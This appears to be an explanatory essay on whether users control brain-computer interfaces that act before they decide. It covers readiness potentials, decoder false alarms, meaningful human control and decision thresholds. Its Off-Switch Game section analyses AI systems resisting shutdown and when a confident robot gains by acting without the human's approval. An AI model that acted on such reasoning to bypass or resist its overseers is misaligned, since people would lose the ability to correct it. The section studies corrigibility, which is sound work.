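# Human control over systems that act on predicted intent

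## The question and the concepts it needs

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. The device can be a computer, a wheelchair or a robotic arm, and the review *Using brain-computer interfaces* also includes the user's own muscles. Most BCIs act only when the user tries to do something. But brain activity starts to change before a person moves, and sometimes before she has decided to, so a device that responds to these early changes can begin an action its user has not yet decided on. It is not obvious whether she controls an action that begins this way.

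Suppose a woman paralysed from the neck down has electrodes in her brain and a robotic arm on her wheelchair. A cup of coffee is on the table, and she has been thinking on and off about drinking it. The arm starts moving towards the cup. Three hundred milliseconds later, she decides to reach for it. The arm takes two seconds to get there, then brings the cup to her mouth, and she drinks. She may well feel that she moved the arm. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, and it does not always match a person's actual control.

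The case is invented, but it resembles others. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, imagine a robotic arm that responds to "both conscious intentions and subconscious preparatory signals". In a real trial, Nancy Smith, who was paralysed in a car crash, played simple tunes by imagining an on-screen keyboard. One of her implants was in the posterior parietal cortex, a region associated with planning. Richard Andersen, who led the trial, says in Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* that the system detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously attempted to play.

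### From leaning to effect

The order of events matters a good deal in what follows. For the cup it runs like this:

| Stage | What happens | What a device could do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning | She is thirsty, glances at the cup and has half a mind to drink | Estimate the goal from her gaze and habits |
| Preparation | Her brain begins to specify a reach | Read the likely target and start moving (the invented arm starts here) |
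| Commitment | She settles on reaching for the cup now | Start in response to her decision |
| Movement | The arm travels for two seconds | Steer, correct or stop |
| Effect | The hand closes and lifts; the coffee may spill | Put the cup back, if that still helps |

Commitment is the point at which a person has settled on doing a particular thing now. A device acts early if it starts an action before that point. The arm acted 300 milliseconds early.

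Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, measured how closely the later stages follow one another in one paralysed man. He had 96 electrodes in his primary motor cortex, the last cortical area on the way to movement. When a decoder, a trained program that estimates from signals what a person intends, detected an attempt to close his hand, electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), a current through the skin that makes a muscle contract, closed the hand around a ball. A tone sounded 300 milliseconds later. After each trial he used a clock face to report when he had intended to move, when he had moved, or when he had heard the tone. He placed the intention 71 milliseconds before the movement and the tone 314 milliseconds after it. All his reported times were about half a second early, so only the gaps between them are very informative. The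 results also come from a single man with long practice on the system.

A head start of 300 milliseconds is large compared with a gap of 71. Some of it could come from a more sensitive trigger. The decoder in that study crossed a lower threshold, five standard deviations above its own noise, about 70 milliseconds before the hand moved. Setting the trigger there would gain time but presumably cause more mistakes. The rest has to come from earlier brain activity. One candidate is the readiness potential, a slow change in scalp recordings that emerges up to two seconds before a voluntary movement, according to *Anticipation Before Action* (2026).

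In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) took such early signals from the motor areas of monkeys, recorded before the cue to move, and fed them to a simulated robot arm. A single brief reading was enough to drive a complete grasp, with cameras and joint sensors guiding the rest. The monkeys never operated the arm. They were also waiting for permission to make a reach whose target they may already have known, so the result shows that the "what" can be read before movement, but gives much less evidence about whether the "now" can. Li and colleagues also note that the premotor cortex represents candidate reaches before one is selected, so a brain preparing a reach has not necessarily settled on it.

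Noel and colleagues recorded when a man said he had formed an intention, and Andersen speaks of a conscious attempt, but a person might settle on something slightly before noticing that she has. A device could then act after she has decided but before she is aware of it. The invented case rules this out by stipulating that the woman has not settled on anything when the arm starts.

### Three things "intent" can mean

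Engineers often write that a BCI decodes the user's intent, but the word covers at least three states, which Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, distinguish by function. A distal intention is a plan, such as to have coffee at some point this morning. It sets a goal and organises the steps towards it, and it can last for months. A proximal intention ties the plan to the present situation and includes the decision to start now. A motor intention specifies the movement itself in a form the body can carry out, and the person is at best partly aware of its content. It still reflects the person's purpose, so someone who means to drink from a cup grasps it differently from someone who means to turn it upside down.

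The woman had the plan, or something close to it, and her brain was preparing the reach, but she had not decided to start it. So "the arm acted on her intent" is true if intent means the plan or the motor preparation, and false if it means the decision to act now. Commitment, as used here, refers to that decision.

Thinnes-Elker, Iljina and colleagues (2012), in *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing*, applied the same three-part division to devices. In their first example, a wheelchair user may intend to turn right immediately, in a few seconds, or next Wednesday, and the chair should respond differently to each. They also worry about motor intentions that arise without a decision, as when a smoker reaches for the packet without having decided to. A device that carried these out could do something its user had resolved not to do, but one that ignored them all would lose the automatic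 reactions that people rely on when driving. Thinnes-Elker and colleagues see no general rule for which ones a device should execute, and any such rule would probably have to depend on what the action can damage.

A system could also mistake an urge for an intention. A person can want to scratch a mosquito bite or punch a rude companion without intending to do either. If the woman with the cup had promised her doctor to give up coffee, a strong craving for it would be evidence that she had an urge to drink it, but not that she intended to.

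The early arm resembles a philosophical puzzle. A man intends to kneel and propose marriage, but on seeing his beloved he is so overcome that his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention caused the movement he intended, yet he collapsed rather than knelt. Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest that the motor intention is often missing in such cases, so the plan produces the result without the mechanisms that normally produce action. In the case of the cup, the motor preparation is present and plays its usual role, but her decision is missing.

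### Signals, commands and mistakes

The signals a device can record depend on where its sensors are. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity from the scalp, where the signals of huge populations of neurons are averaged together. Electromyography (EMG) records electrical activity from muscles. Meta's wristband uses EMG to turn small signals in the forearm into digital commands. Implanted electrodes like the woman's record a clearer signal from particular groups of neurons, but they require surgery.

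An active BCI responds to something the user does on purpose, such as imagining a button press. A reactive BCI responds to the brain's reaction to something the user sees or hears, such as a wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after an event that matters to her. Writers disagree about how voluntary the reactive kind is. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, describes the signals as involuntary responses, while Le Bars, Chokron and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical Perspective on an Ideomotor Brain-Computer Interface*, stress that the user voluntarily directs her attention to the stimulus. Both can be right, since she may choose what to look at without choosing how her brain reacts.

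The early arm fits neither description well. When it starts, the woman is not doing anything to command it, and nothing has flashed or beeped. Its input is closer to that of a passive BCI, Le Bars and colleagues' term for a system that monitors activity the user does not produce deliberately and uses it to adapt her surroundings or issue a warning. The early arm, however, uses its input to carry out a full reach.

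Even an active BCI can act before its user has decided. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, plays chess by imagining where the cursor should go. Mehta points out that Arbaugh might picture a pawn on one square and then another while he is still weighing the moves, and that imagining a move to consider it activates much the same brain areas as imagining it to make it. The decoder could then play a move he was only considering. This argument is conceptual, and how often this would happen depends on the decoder and the user's training.

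A false activation is a device action triggered when the person did not intend one. It can be caused by noise in the recording or by a decoder that mistakes one state for another. False activations are hard to count when the device acts before the person has decided, because whether the action was a mistake depends on what happens next. If the woman goes on to decide that she wants the coffee, the reach will be logged as successful, though slightly early. If the telephone rings and she forgets about the coffee, starting the reach was a mistake, even though the arm and her brain need not have differed at that moment from the successful case.

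A person vetoes an action when she cancels it after she has prepared it or the device has started it, but before its effect is final. Vetoing involves an intention not to act, which Thinnes-Elker and colleagues treat as a kind of intention in its own right. They cite brain-imaging work that links deliberate restraint to a different region from those active when someone intends to act. A decoder that detects only preparation could therefore miss a clear veto.

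### Meaningful human control

The most developed general account of what it takes to control a machine that acts by itself comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaigning organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase spread quickly, but it still has no universally accepted definition (Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed a philosophical account of it. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, on which a person controls an action if it comes from a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Phobias and potent drugs can stop the mechanism from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can mean that it isn't the person's own. Santoni de Sio and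 van den Hoven allowed the mechanism to include machines, and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. The test is counterfactual: the arm goes to the cup if the woman wants the cup, but it would have gone to the glass of water if she had wanted that, and stayed where it was if she had wanted nothing. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury responds to temperature but not humidity. A system can perform well and still fail the test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies without error, but had learned to detect snow in the background. Similarly, an arm that always goes to the nearest object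 would perform well if the only object on the table were the cup the woman wanted.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine. Each group meets only one requirement, so nobody satisfies the condition. The same could happen with the arm if its engineers know that it starts on predictions but regard the user as being in charge, while the user agrees that she is in charge but believes that it moves only when she decides.

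Engineers and officials often use plainer terms. A person is in the loop if the system waits for her decision before each action, and on the loop if the system acts by itself while she watches and can intervene. Some critics of autonomous weapons want a human decision shortly before every attack, which would put a person in the loop. A pilot is on the loop if a collision avoidance system swerves by default but she can override it. These labels describe a person's role in the process, and she can fill that role without contributing anything. For example, someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that she is in control.

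In the cup example, the woman is not in the loop, because the arm did not wait for her. She is on the loop only if she can notice the movement and stop it in time. Tracing may well be satisfied, since she may have read the manual, know that the arm anticipates her, and accept that a broken cup will be her responsibility. The arm may also be excellent at tracking, staying still on mornings when she does not want coffee and reaching for the water when she prefers it. It can track her reasons perfectly and still act without her decision, because people have good reasons for many things they never decide to do.

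Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would not think the missing decision rules out control, because they hold that a person can exercise control by setting up a system properly in advance, without being close to the effect in time or space. This is persuasive for a self-driving car, whose purpose is to take over the driving. It is less clearly right for a device that replaces a limb, since people do not normally hand decisions over to their arms. The conditions are also weaker than they first appear. Tracking requires only that the reasons be those of some relevant human being, who could be a designer or a hospital manager. Both conditions are also only necessary, so meeting them does not guarantee that a system is under control.

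Much depends on what happens after the arm starts moving. Suppose that within those 300 milliseconds she sees that the coffee is steaming hot. If the arm halts, it is still following her reasons. If it works like Li and colleagues' robot, which reads the target once and keeps it for the whole grasp, it will continue smoothly towards a cup she no longer wants. Measuring whether grasps succeed cannot distinguish the two designs. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) warns more generally that when the assistance performs most of the task, scores can rise while the user's agency becomes ambiguous.

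So we cannot tell from the two conditions whether she was in control of the reach. Three more specific questions help answer this. Could she have stopped the arm before it closed on the cup? Did she permit it to start on a prediction, either that morning or when she agreed to use it? And is the reach her act, or something the arm did that she turned out to want?

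## What brain and muscle signals reveal before an action

The arm in the invented case starts 300 milliseconds before the woman decides to reach. To do so, it needs a signal that changes at least that early, and that looks different when she is about to decide than when she is merely thinking about coffee. The main candidates, roughly from earliest to latest, are these:

| Signal | Typical lead | Main weakness |
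|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the posterior parietal cortex | About 1 second before movement, sometimes nearly 2 | Needs surgery; planning can look like acting |
| Readiness potential (EEG) | About 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before movement | Hard to detect before any single movement |
| Brain and muscle responses before emergency braking | About 130 milliseconds earlier than the pedals and the car's motion | Nearly two false alarms an hour |
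| Gaze | Often before the reach begins | Shows interest in an object, which may come to nothing |
| Muscle activity | Tens of milliseconds before movement | Leaves very little time to gain |

Researchers measured these leads in different tasks and against different events, so they are only roughly comparable.

### Neurons that plan movements

Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues trained a decoder on Nancy Smith's attempts to move individual fingers and linked each finger to a key on an on-screen piano. It worked, but sometimes she felt that "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it", as if the system knew the tune. To explain this, their paper *Implicit mechanisms of intention* (2022) examined when neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, the area the decoder was reading, become active relative to a person's urge to move.

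The experiment had two participants, Smith and one other, both paralysed by injuries high in the spinal cord. A cue told the participant either to shrug a shoulder, which both could still do, or to try to squeeze a hand, which neither could. A dial then went round a clock face every 2.3 seconds. After at least one full turn, the participant made or attempted the movement whenever the urge came, and afterwards reported where the dial had been when they felt the urge. The neurons' activity rose sharply hundreds of milliseconds before the reported urge, and about a second before the movement. Electrodes on the shoulder muscle confirmed that Smith had not already begun to shrug. The rise was also visible on single trials, which matters for a device that has only one chance to read each movement.

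The time between urge and movement varied from trial to trial, so Aflalo and colleagues could check whether the neurons' activity was timed to the urge or to the movement. When a neuron's activity was tied more closely to one than the other, it was tied to the movement. This suggests that the neurons help produce movement and that the feeling of wanting to move arises elsewhere. Aflalo and colleagues consider the question unsettled because muscle recordings and clock reports are very different kinds of measurement.

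In another experiment, Smith decided before each cue whether to take part in that trial. She took part in about 65% of 286 trials. When she had opted in, her neurons responded to the cue by coding the movement it named, but when she had opted out, that activity did not appear or faded quickly. So the early activity depended on her earlier choice, although the researchers could not find that choice in the neurons they recorded.

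Finally, they let her choose freely between a shrug, a thumb movement and an index finger movement, and told her to move as soon as she had chosen. Half of the gaps between her movements were longer than 1.9 seconds. Even when the gap was that long, the neurons carried information about the next movement at about the time she was making the current one. But she did not report when she made each choice, so she may have chosen ahead despite the instruction. Aflalo and colleagues speculate that the same early coding explains what happened at the piano, where her brain would have been preparing one note while she was still playing another. That fits her description well, but the experiments timed shrugs and squeezes rather than notes.

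### The readiness potential

The clock method comes from the physiologist Benjamin Libet, whose 1983 experiment is the usual evidence for the claim that our brains decide before we do. Libet recorded people's EEG while they flicked their wrists whenever they felt the urge and noted the time of the urge on a fast-moving clock. The readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement and 350 to 400 milliseconds before the reported decision, according to *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism*. That puts the decision about 200 milliseconds before the movement. When people said they had planned ahead, the potential began about 1,050 milliseconds before the movement, as Liljenström (2021) notes in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*. Libet concluded that the brain starts to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding on it.

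These times come from averages. The noise in an EEG recording is about ten times as large as the readiness potential, so researchers have generally had to average more than 30 movements to see it, as Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) explain in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*. They report that attempts to detect it in real time predicted movement only modestly better than chance. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* reports that the voltage shifts in the opposite direction on roughly a third of individual trials.

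The average may also give a false picture of what happens in the brain. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that the early part of the potential is largely random drift. On their account, a person who has agreed to move at some point raises the activity of her motor system to just below a threshold. Spontaneous fluctuations then carry it over the threshold at some unpredictable moment, and she moves. In their model, the activity *x* changes over a short time *dt* by

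*dx* = (*I* − *kx*)*dt* + *cξ*√*dt*

where *I* is a constant push from the general intention to move, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, *ξ* is random noise and *c* sets the size of the noise. The activity climbs to around *I*/*k* and then wanders until it happens to reach the threshold.

This model produces a readiness potential because of how researchers select their data. Suppose someone averaged a river's water levels over the days before each flood. The average would rise smoothly towards the flood, but it would leave out the many days when the river rose and then fell again without flooding. Similarly, experimenters average the brain activity that came before movements and leave out the fluctuations that didn't lead to one.

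Schurger and colleagues set the model's parameters using only how long people waited before moving, and it then closely reproduced the early shape of the potential. To test a new prediction, they also had people wait to move spontaneously but press the button at once if they heard an occasional click. If activity is always drifting, some clicks should arrive when it is already near the threshold, and those responses should be fast. The fastest third of responses followed a slow negative shift in the EEG that began well before the click. Since nobody could have known when the click would come, the shift was probably not preparation for it.

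The model is plausible, but several findings complicate it. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that EEG recordings vary less from trial to trial as a self-initiated action approaches, which could mean that consistent preparation is under way. Schurger and colleagues reply in the 2021 review that the model can accommodate this if the noise shrinks over time. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* describes the evidence for random fluctuations as only indirect so far. Aflalo and colleagues accept the general idea of a threshold, but activity in the neurons they recorded rose earlier than the model's final 150 milliseconds, and in a pattern specific to the coming movement.

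### Has the device found a decision?

Suppose the arm starts as soon as it detects a readiness potential. If Libet was right, the woman's brain has already initiated the reach, and she will find out about it roughly a third of a second later. A brain event she doesn't know about may not count as her settling on anything, but the arm would at least be detecting something like a decision.

If the drift account is right, she has not yet decided to move when the arm starts. Her brain is in a state that often leads to a decision but could just as easily have passed without one. The arm turns that fluctuation into a reach she might have made half a second later or not at all. To respond to a decision, the arm would have to detect when the signal crosses the threshold, which Schurger and colleagues place about 150 milliseconds before the movement. That would save a little time, but the arm would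 not be acting before she had decided.

Schurger and colleagues use the example of someone who reaches for a cup of coffee while reading the newspaper. She has put the cup within reach and will take a sip sooner or later, but there may be no reason why she does it now rather than 500 milliseconds from now. A robotic arm that chooses the moment for her takes away very little control if only the timing is open, but much more if she has not decided whether to drink the coffee.

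Aflalo and colleagues think the decision that matters comes much earlier, when the participant chooses to do the trial. *The performance of mind* makes a similar point about Libet's participants, who had already consciously decided to flick their wrists and only had to settle when. In the terms used earlier, they had a plan, and the experiment measured how the brain carried it out. This is a good reason not to read too much into Libet's result, and a reason to doubt that signals from such experiments would be equally informative at the breakfast table. Unlike the woman with her coffee, a participant has agreed to move within the next several seconds and will nearly always do so.

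It is also unclear whether people can tell when the early potential is present. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. On roughly half the trials, a tone sounded first, and the students had to hold still and report whether they had been preparing to move. The early potential before the tone was no larger when they said yes than when they said no. It appeared only on trials where they failed to stop and pressed the key anyway. When Gavenas and colleagues mixed those trials in with the "yes" trials, they reproduced the link between the early potential and awareness that earlier studies had reported. "Yes" answers did go with a drop in a faster rhythm, the beta rhythm, over the motor cortex shortly before the tone. A device that starts on the early potential may therefore act when its user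 would not say she was getting ready to move.

### Braking, gaze and muscles

Drivers who brake in an emergency are responding to something they see, so their brains produce a different set of signals. In *EEG potentials predict upcoming emergency brakings during simulated driving* (2011), Stefan Haufe and colleagues had 18 people drive in a simulator at 100 kilometres an hour, 20 metres behind a car that braked hard every 20 to 40 seconds. They recorded EEG from 64 places on the scalp and EMG from the right leg, along with the movement of the pedals and the car. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016), a review by the same group, describes three overlapping brain responses: one to the flash of the brake lights, one to its importance, and a readiness potential as the driver prepared to press the pedal. None of these is specific to braking, but Haufe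 told MIT Technology Review that the combination is specific to sudden emergencies.

A detector that used every sensor recognised the emergency about 130 milliseconds sooner than one without EEG and EMG. In *Put the brakes on using your brain power* (2011), Haufe attributes this mainly to the EEG. At 100 kilometres an hour, the earlier detection shortens the stopping distance by 3.66 metres. The group later repeated the study with 20 drivers in a real car on a test track and got similar results. Blankertz and colleagues note that a driver may start preparing to brake and then see that it would be better to steer round the obstacle. An automatic brake could remove that option. They cite an experiment on cancelling a prepared movement, which shows that people can change their minds at this stage.

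An action can be detected earlier if the driver is waiting for a cue. *Hybrid Systems to Boost EEG-Based Real-Time Action Decoding in Car Driving Scenarios* reports that researchers could distinguish braking from continuing to drive about 320 milliseconds before the movement, with a classification score of 0.77. The drivers in those studies were warned that a cue to act was coming, which rarely happens in real emergencies.

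People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so an eye tracker can help a device identify which object a person wants. But people also look at many things they never pick up. The woman may look at the cup because it is steaming or close to the edge of the table. The arm can use her gaze to determine where to go if she reaches, but gaze gives little indication of when or whether she will.

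Muscle activity is the last of these signals to appear. Schurger and colleagues place a sudden rise in the motor cortex's readiness to drive the muscles about 100 milliseconds before the muscle contracts and about 150 milliseconds before a button press on their equipment, so muscle activity leads the press by only about 50 milliseconds. The brain has usually sent its command by then, which makes EMG the best of these signals for detecting that a movement is under way. A person can still tense a muscle without meaning to complete the movement. More seriously for someone like Smith, the muscles she most needs help with give no useful signal, because the command never reaches them.

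### Why laboratory accuracy overstates prediction

In a typical decoding experiment, researchers record many movements, mark when each one happened, and cut out a segment of brain activity at a fixed time before it. They train a decoder to sort these segments, for example into left-hand and right-hand movements, and test it on new segments cut the same way. The decoder never has to detect that a movement is coming, because the researchers chose the segments using the movement times, which a device in use doesn't have in advance.

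In *Predict or classify*, Rusconi and Valleriani (2016) show how large the difference can be between predicting an event and classifying it afterwards. They simulated a walker who takes random steps left or right along a line with a light at each end. The walker presses a button on reaching either end, but the power is on only at rare, random moments, so the light usually stays off. Nobody watching the walker could predict which light would come on next with better than 50% accuracy. Rusconi and Valleriani then analysed the walks as experimenters do, by selecting the occasions when a light came on, aligning the walks to those moments, and training a standard classifier on the walker's earlier positions. Its accuracy was well above 50% several steps before the light came on, and reached 100% at the end.

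The classifier succeeded because it sorted only walks that were about to turn on a light. A walker near the left end shortly before a light comes on is probably about to turn on the left light. An observer who doesn't know that a light is about to come on learns nothing from the same position, because the walker will most likely press a dead button and wander off.

Rusconi and Valleriani challenged a group of brain-imaging studies that seemed to predict, several seconds ahead, which of two buttons a person would press. According to Liljenström, accuracy in the best-known of these studies was at most about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Rusconi and Valleriani show that a classifier's score on selected segments cannot establish that brain activity contains predictive information, though they do not show that it contains none.

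Aflalo and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with real neurons. Their basic decoder compared the current activity with the average patterns for rest and for each movement, and chose the closest, after allowing for how much each pattern varies. On segments cut at known times, it beat every alternative they tried, and in a simplified demonstration with their own recordings it made no errors. But when they applied it continuously through the trial, it often reported a movement just after the cue, well before the participant felt any urge to move. Planning the movement had shifted the activity part of the way from the rest pattern towards the movement pattern, so ordinary variation was enough to make the decoder choose movement.

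To fix this, they added categories for activity such as planning, so the decoder no longer had to label everything as either rest or movement. They also switched to a hidden Markov model, which takes into account the brain's recent states and how likely each is to follow another. Applied to the same recordings, the new decoder reported movements at about the time the participants intended them. It was partly based on the structure of the task, including how long each stage lasted, so it would probably need a good deal of retraining for everyday use, where the stages have no fixed length.

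Aflalo and colleagues point out that the timing of a device's output relative to the user's intention can be "an algorithm design choice". The same neurons could drive an arm that starts early or one that waits, so an engineer who builds the early version can't attribute its timing to the signals alone.

### False activations in continuous use

Even a small error rate produces many false activations when a decoder runs all the time. Suppose the woman's arm checks her brain activity ten times a second, and on 1% of the checks when she does not intend to move, it wrongly detects an intention to move. If she sits still for an hour, the arm will make 36,000 checks and activate falsely 360 times, or once every ten seconds. If she also makes 20 reaches and the arm detects 18 of them, fewer than one in twenty of its activations will be correct.

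The calculation treats each check as independent. But neighbouring checks use much of the same data, so errors come in clusters and there would be fewer distinct false starts. Requiring three positive checks in a row would reduce false starts to about one every 28 hours if errors were independent. But brain activity drifts slowly, so a fluctuation that causes one false positive is likely to cause the next two as well. The extra checks would also take up 200 of the 300 milliseconds that the arm was supposed to gain. Schurger and colleagues expected false alarms to limit any interface that infers intentions from slow fluctuations, because the fluctuations continue when nobody is about to move.

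The braking detector did far better than the invented arm, but even at its best it would have braked wrongly almost twice an hour, according to Science News. At ten checks a second, two false alarms an hour would mean about one error in 18,000 checks. The simulator still made the detector look more reliable than it would be on the road, because emergencies came about every 30 seconds, or some 120 an hour, so two false alarms were a small share of all activations. A real driver may go months without an emergency, and nearly every activation would then be false.

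Neither of the recent systems described earlier had to pick out early intentions in continuous use. Noel and colleagues' decoder ran live but responded only once the user attempted to move, and Li and colleagues' simulated arm took its early reading from the period before a cue. In unpublished work described by Scientific American in November 2025, researchers at the BCI company Synchron found that they could decode an error signal just before a user selected the wrong option on a screen. The signal comes slightly before the user notices the mistake, and the company had not yet decided how to use it. If a device used that signal only to pause, a false alarm would cause a short delay, which is usually much better than an unwanted action.

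A system can also reduce false activations by requiring a second kind of evidence. When Haufe and colleagues did their study, the most advanced braking assistants braked automatically only if external sensors indicated a likely crash and the driver had also begun to use the brake pedal. Haufe said that any commercial version of his detector would have to work alongside other technology. The woman's arm could similarly start only if its camera detected a cup within reach. That would prevent most false starts in an empty room, but it would not help much at breakfast, when the cup is in front of her and she is still making up her mind.

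## How an assistive device decides to act on a predicted goal

At breakfast, the arm detects a cup and a signal from the woman's brain that often comes before a reach, but she may not want the coffee. The engineers who program the arm therefore have to choose how probable it must be that she wants it before the arm starts moving. The right threshold depends on how bad each possible mistake would be for her.

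### The threshold for acting

Eric Horvitz analysed this choice for office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut scanned each email as the user opened it and estimated the probability that she would want to schedule a meeting. It then opened her calendar, asked whether she wanted help, or did nothing.

Leaving the question aside for now, there are four possible outcomes, because the user either has the goal or does not, and the program either acts or does not. Each outcome has some value *u* to the user. If *p* is the probability that she has the goal, the expected value of acting is

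*p* × *u*(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, no goal)

and the expected value of doing nothing is

*p* × *u*(nothing, goal) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(nothing, no goal)

The program should act when acting has the higher expected value. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*T* = *L* / (*L* + *B*)

Here *L* is what the user loses from an unwanted action, compared with no action, and *B* is what she gains from a wanted one.

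Suppose fetching coffee the woman wants is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. Fetching coffee she does not want is worth −10, because the arm may spill it on her. Then *L* is 10 and *B* is 1, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. At a probability of 0.9, the expected value of acting is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the arm should stay still even though she probably wants the coffee.

The threshold changes with the situation. If the cup has a lid and the harm from an unwanted reach is only 1, the threshold falls to 0.5. If she is very thirsty and nobody else is in the house, the harm from failing to bring a drink she wants might be 4. *B* is then 5, and the threshold for the open cup falls to 0.67. Horvitz gives similar examples for software. The threshold should rise when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window then does more harm, and fall when she is in a hurry,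 because a lack of help does more harm.

A device can also lower its threshold by doing less. When LookOut could not identify which day an email referred to, it displayed the whole week and left the rest to the user. The arm could similarly lift off its rest and stop well short of the table. If this partial movement has a value of 0.3 when she wants the coffee and −0.1 when she does not, a 0.25 probability that she wants it is enough to justify moving.

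All these results depend on the payoffs, and nobody has measured how much worse a spill is than a missed coffee. LookOut came with default payoffs, but users could replace them or set the thresholds directly. An arm could offer the same choice, so its user could require more certainty for hot drinks than for the television remote.

### Waiting for the person

Asking the user takes some of her attention but avoids most unwanted actions. For a robotic arm, the equivalent is to wait until she decides. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine should leave the final decision to a person. The paper is about AI systems that might resist being turned off, but its analysis applies equally well to the arm.

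In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for her, but only she knows what the action is worth to her. If she always permits actions that benefit her and stops those that harm her, waiting is never worse than acting, because it prevents only the harmful actions.

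With the payoffs from before and a probability of 0.95, acting at once is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. If the arm waits and she answers correctly, she gets the coffee in the 95% of cases where she wants it and nothing happens in the rest, so waiting is worth 0.95. The original game does not charge for delay. If delay costs *c*, waiting is worth 0.95 − *c*, and acting early pays only if *c* is more than 0.5. In general, acting beats waiting only if

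*c* > 10 × (1 − *p*)

so the cost of delay has to exceed the expected harm from unwanted reaches.

This condition is hard to meet at breakfast. Starting early saves the arm 300 milliseconds on a two-second reach. Even if that delay made the coffee worth one percent less to her, which seems like an overestimate, the arm would need a probability above 0.999 to justify starting early. An emergency brake is different because a fraction of a second can determine whether there is a collision.

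The case for waiting also depends on how reliably the person responds. Suppose that she gives the wrong answer with the same probability whether or not she wants the coffee. Sometimes she stops a reach she wanted, and sometimes she lets through one she did not. The table shows when acting at once becomes the better choice:

| Probability that she wants the coffee | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if delay is free and she never errs | Acting wins if delay costs more than | Or, with free delay, if she errs more often than |
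|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 1% |

As the arm becomes more confident, it takes less and less unreliability on her part to justify ignoring her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version, in which the robot's belief about the value of the action, *U*, is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is then

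*σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*)

where *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human permits an action worth *U*, *π*′ is the slope of that function, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her answers depend strongly on what the action is worth to her. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. They also model a person who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, which makes waiting look better than the table does. Someone who has a fraction of a second to react may well make her mistakes when a great deal is at stake.

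Their example of an unreliable human is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the child cannot judge how well the car is doing it. They add that this argument would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability. That is ethically right, but the formula does not guarantee it. It depends only on how well the human's responses match what is good for her, and a noisy decoder weakens that match just as poor judgement does. If an EEG system misreads one in ten of the woman's answers, an arm that predicts her goal with 99% confidence will do better, on these payoffs, by not consulting her. The people with the least reliable signals would then have the least control, although nothing is wrong with their judgement. A better remedy would be to give them a more reliable way to answer.

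### When the confidence is wrong

Now suppose the arm's probabilities are no longer accurate. It assigns a probability of 0.99 to the woman wanting the coffee in situations where she wants it only 90% of the time, and waiting reduces the value of the outcome by 0.2. The arm calculates that acting is worth 0.89 and waiting 0.79, so it acts. Acting is actually worth −0.1, which is 0.8 less than the 0.7 that waiting is worth. By acting, the arm also skips the step at which she could have corrected it.

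*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit that the robot acts on a subjective belief about a value that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be ineffective.

Decoders may well be overconfident, since laboratory accuracy tends to overstate how well they perform in continuous use. The arm's predictions need to be calibrated, so that when it assigns a goal a probability of 0.95, it is right about 95% of the time. Engineers would have to check this in the user's home, including during the long stretches when she wants nothing from the arm.

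A more basic objection is that the game assumes the human already knows what the action is worth to her. If the woman with the coffee hasn't made up her mind, waiting would give her time to decide, as well as giving the arm information about what she wants.

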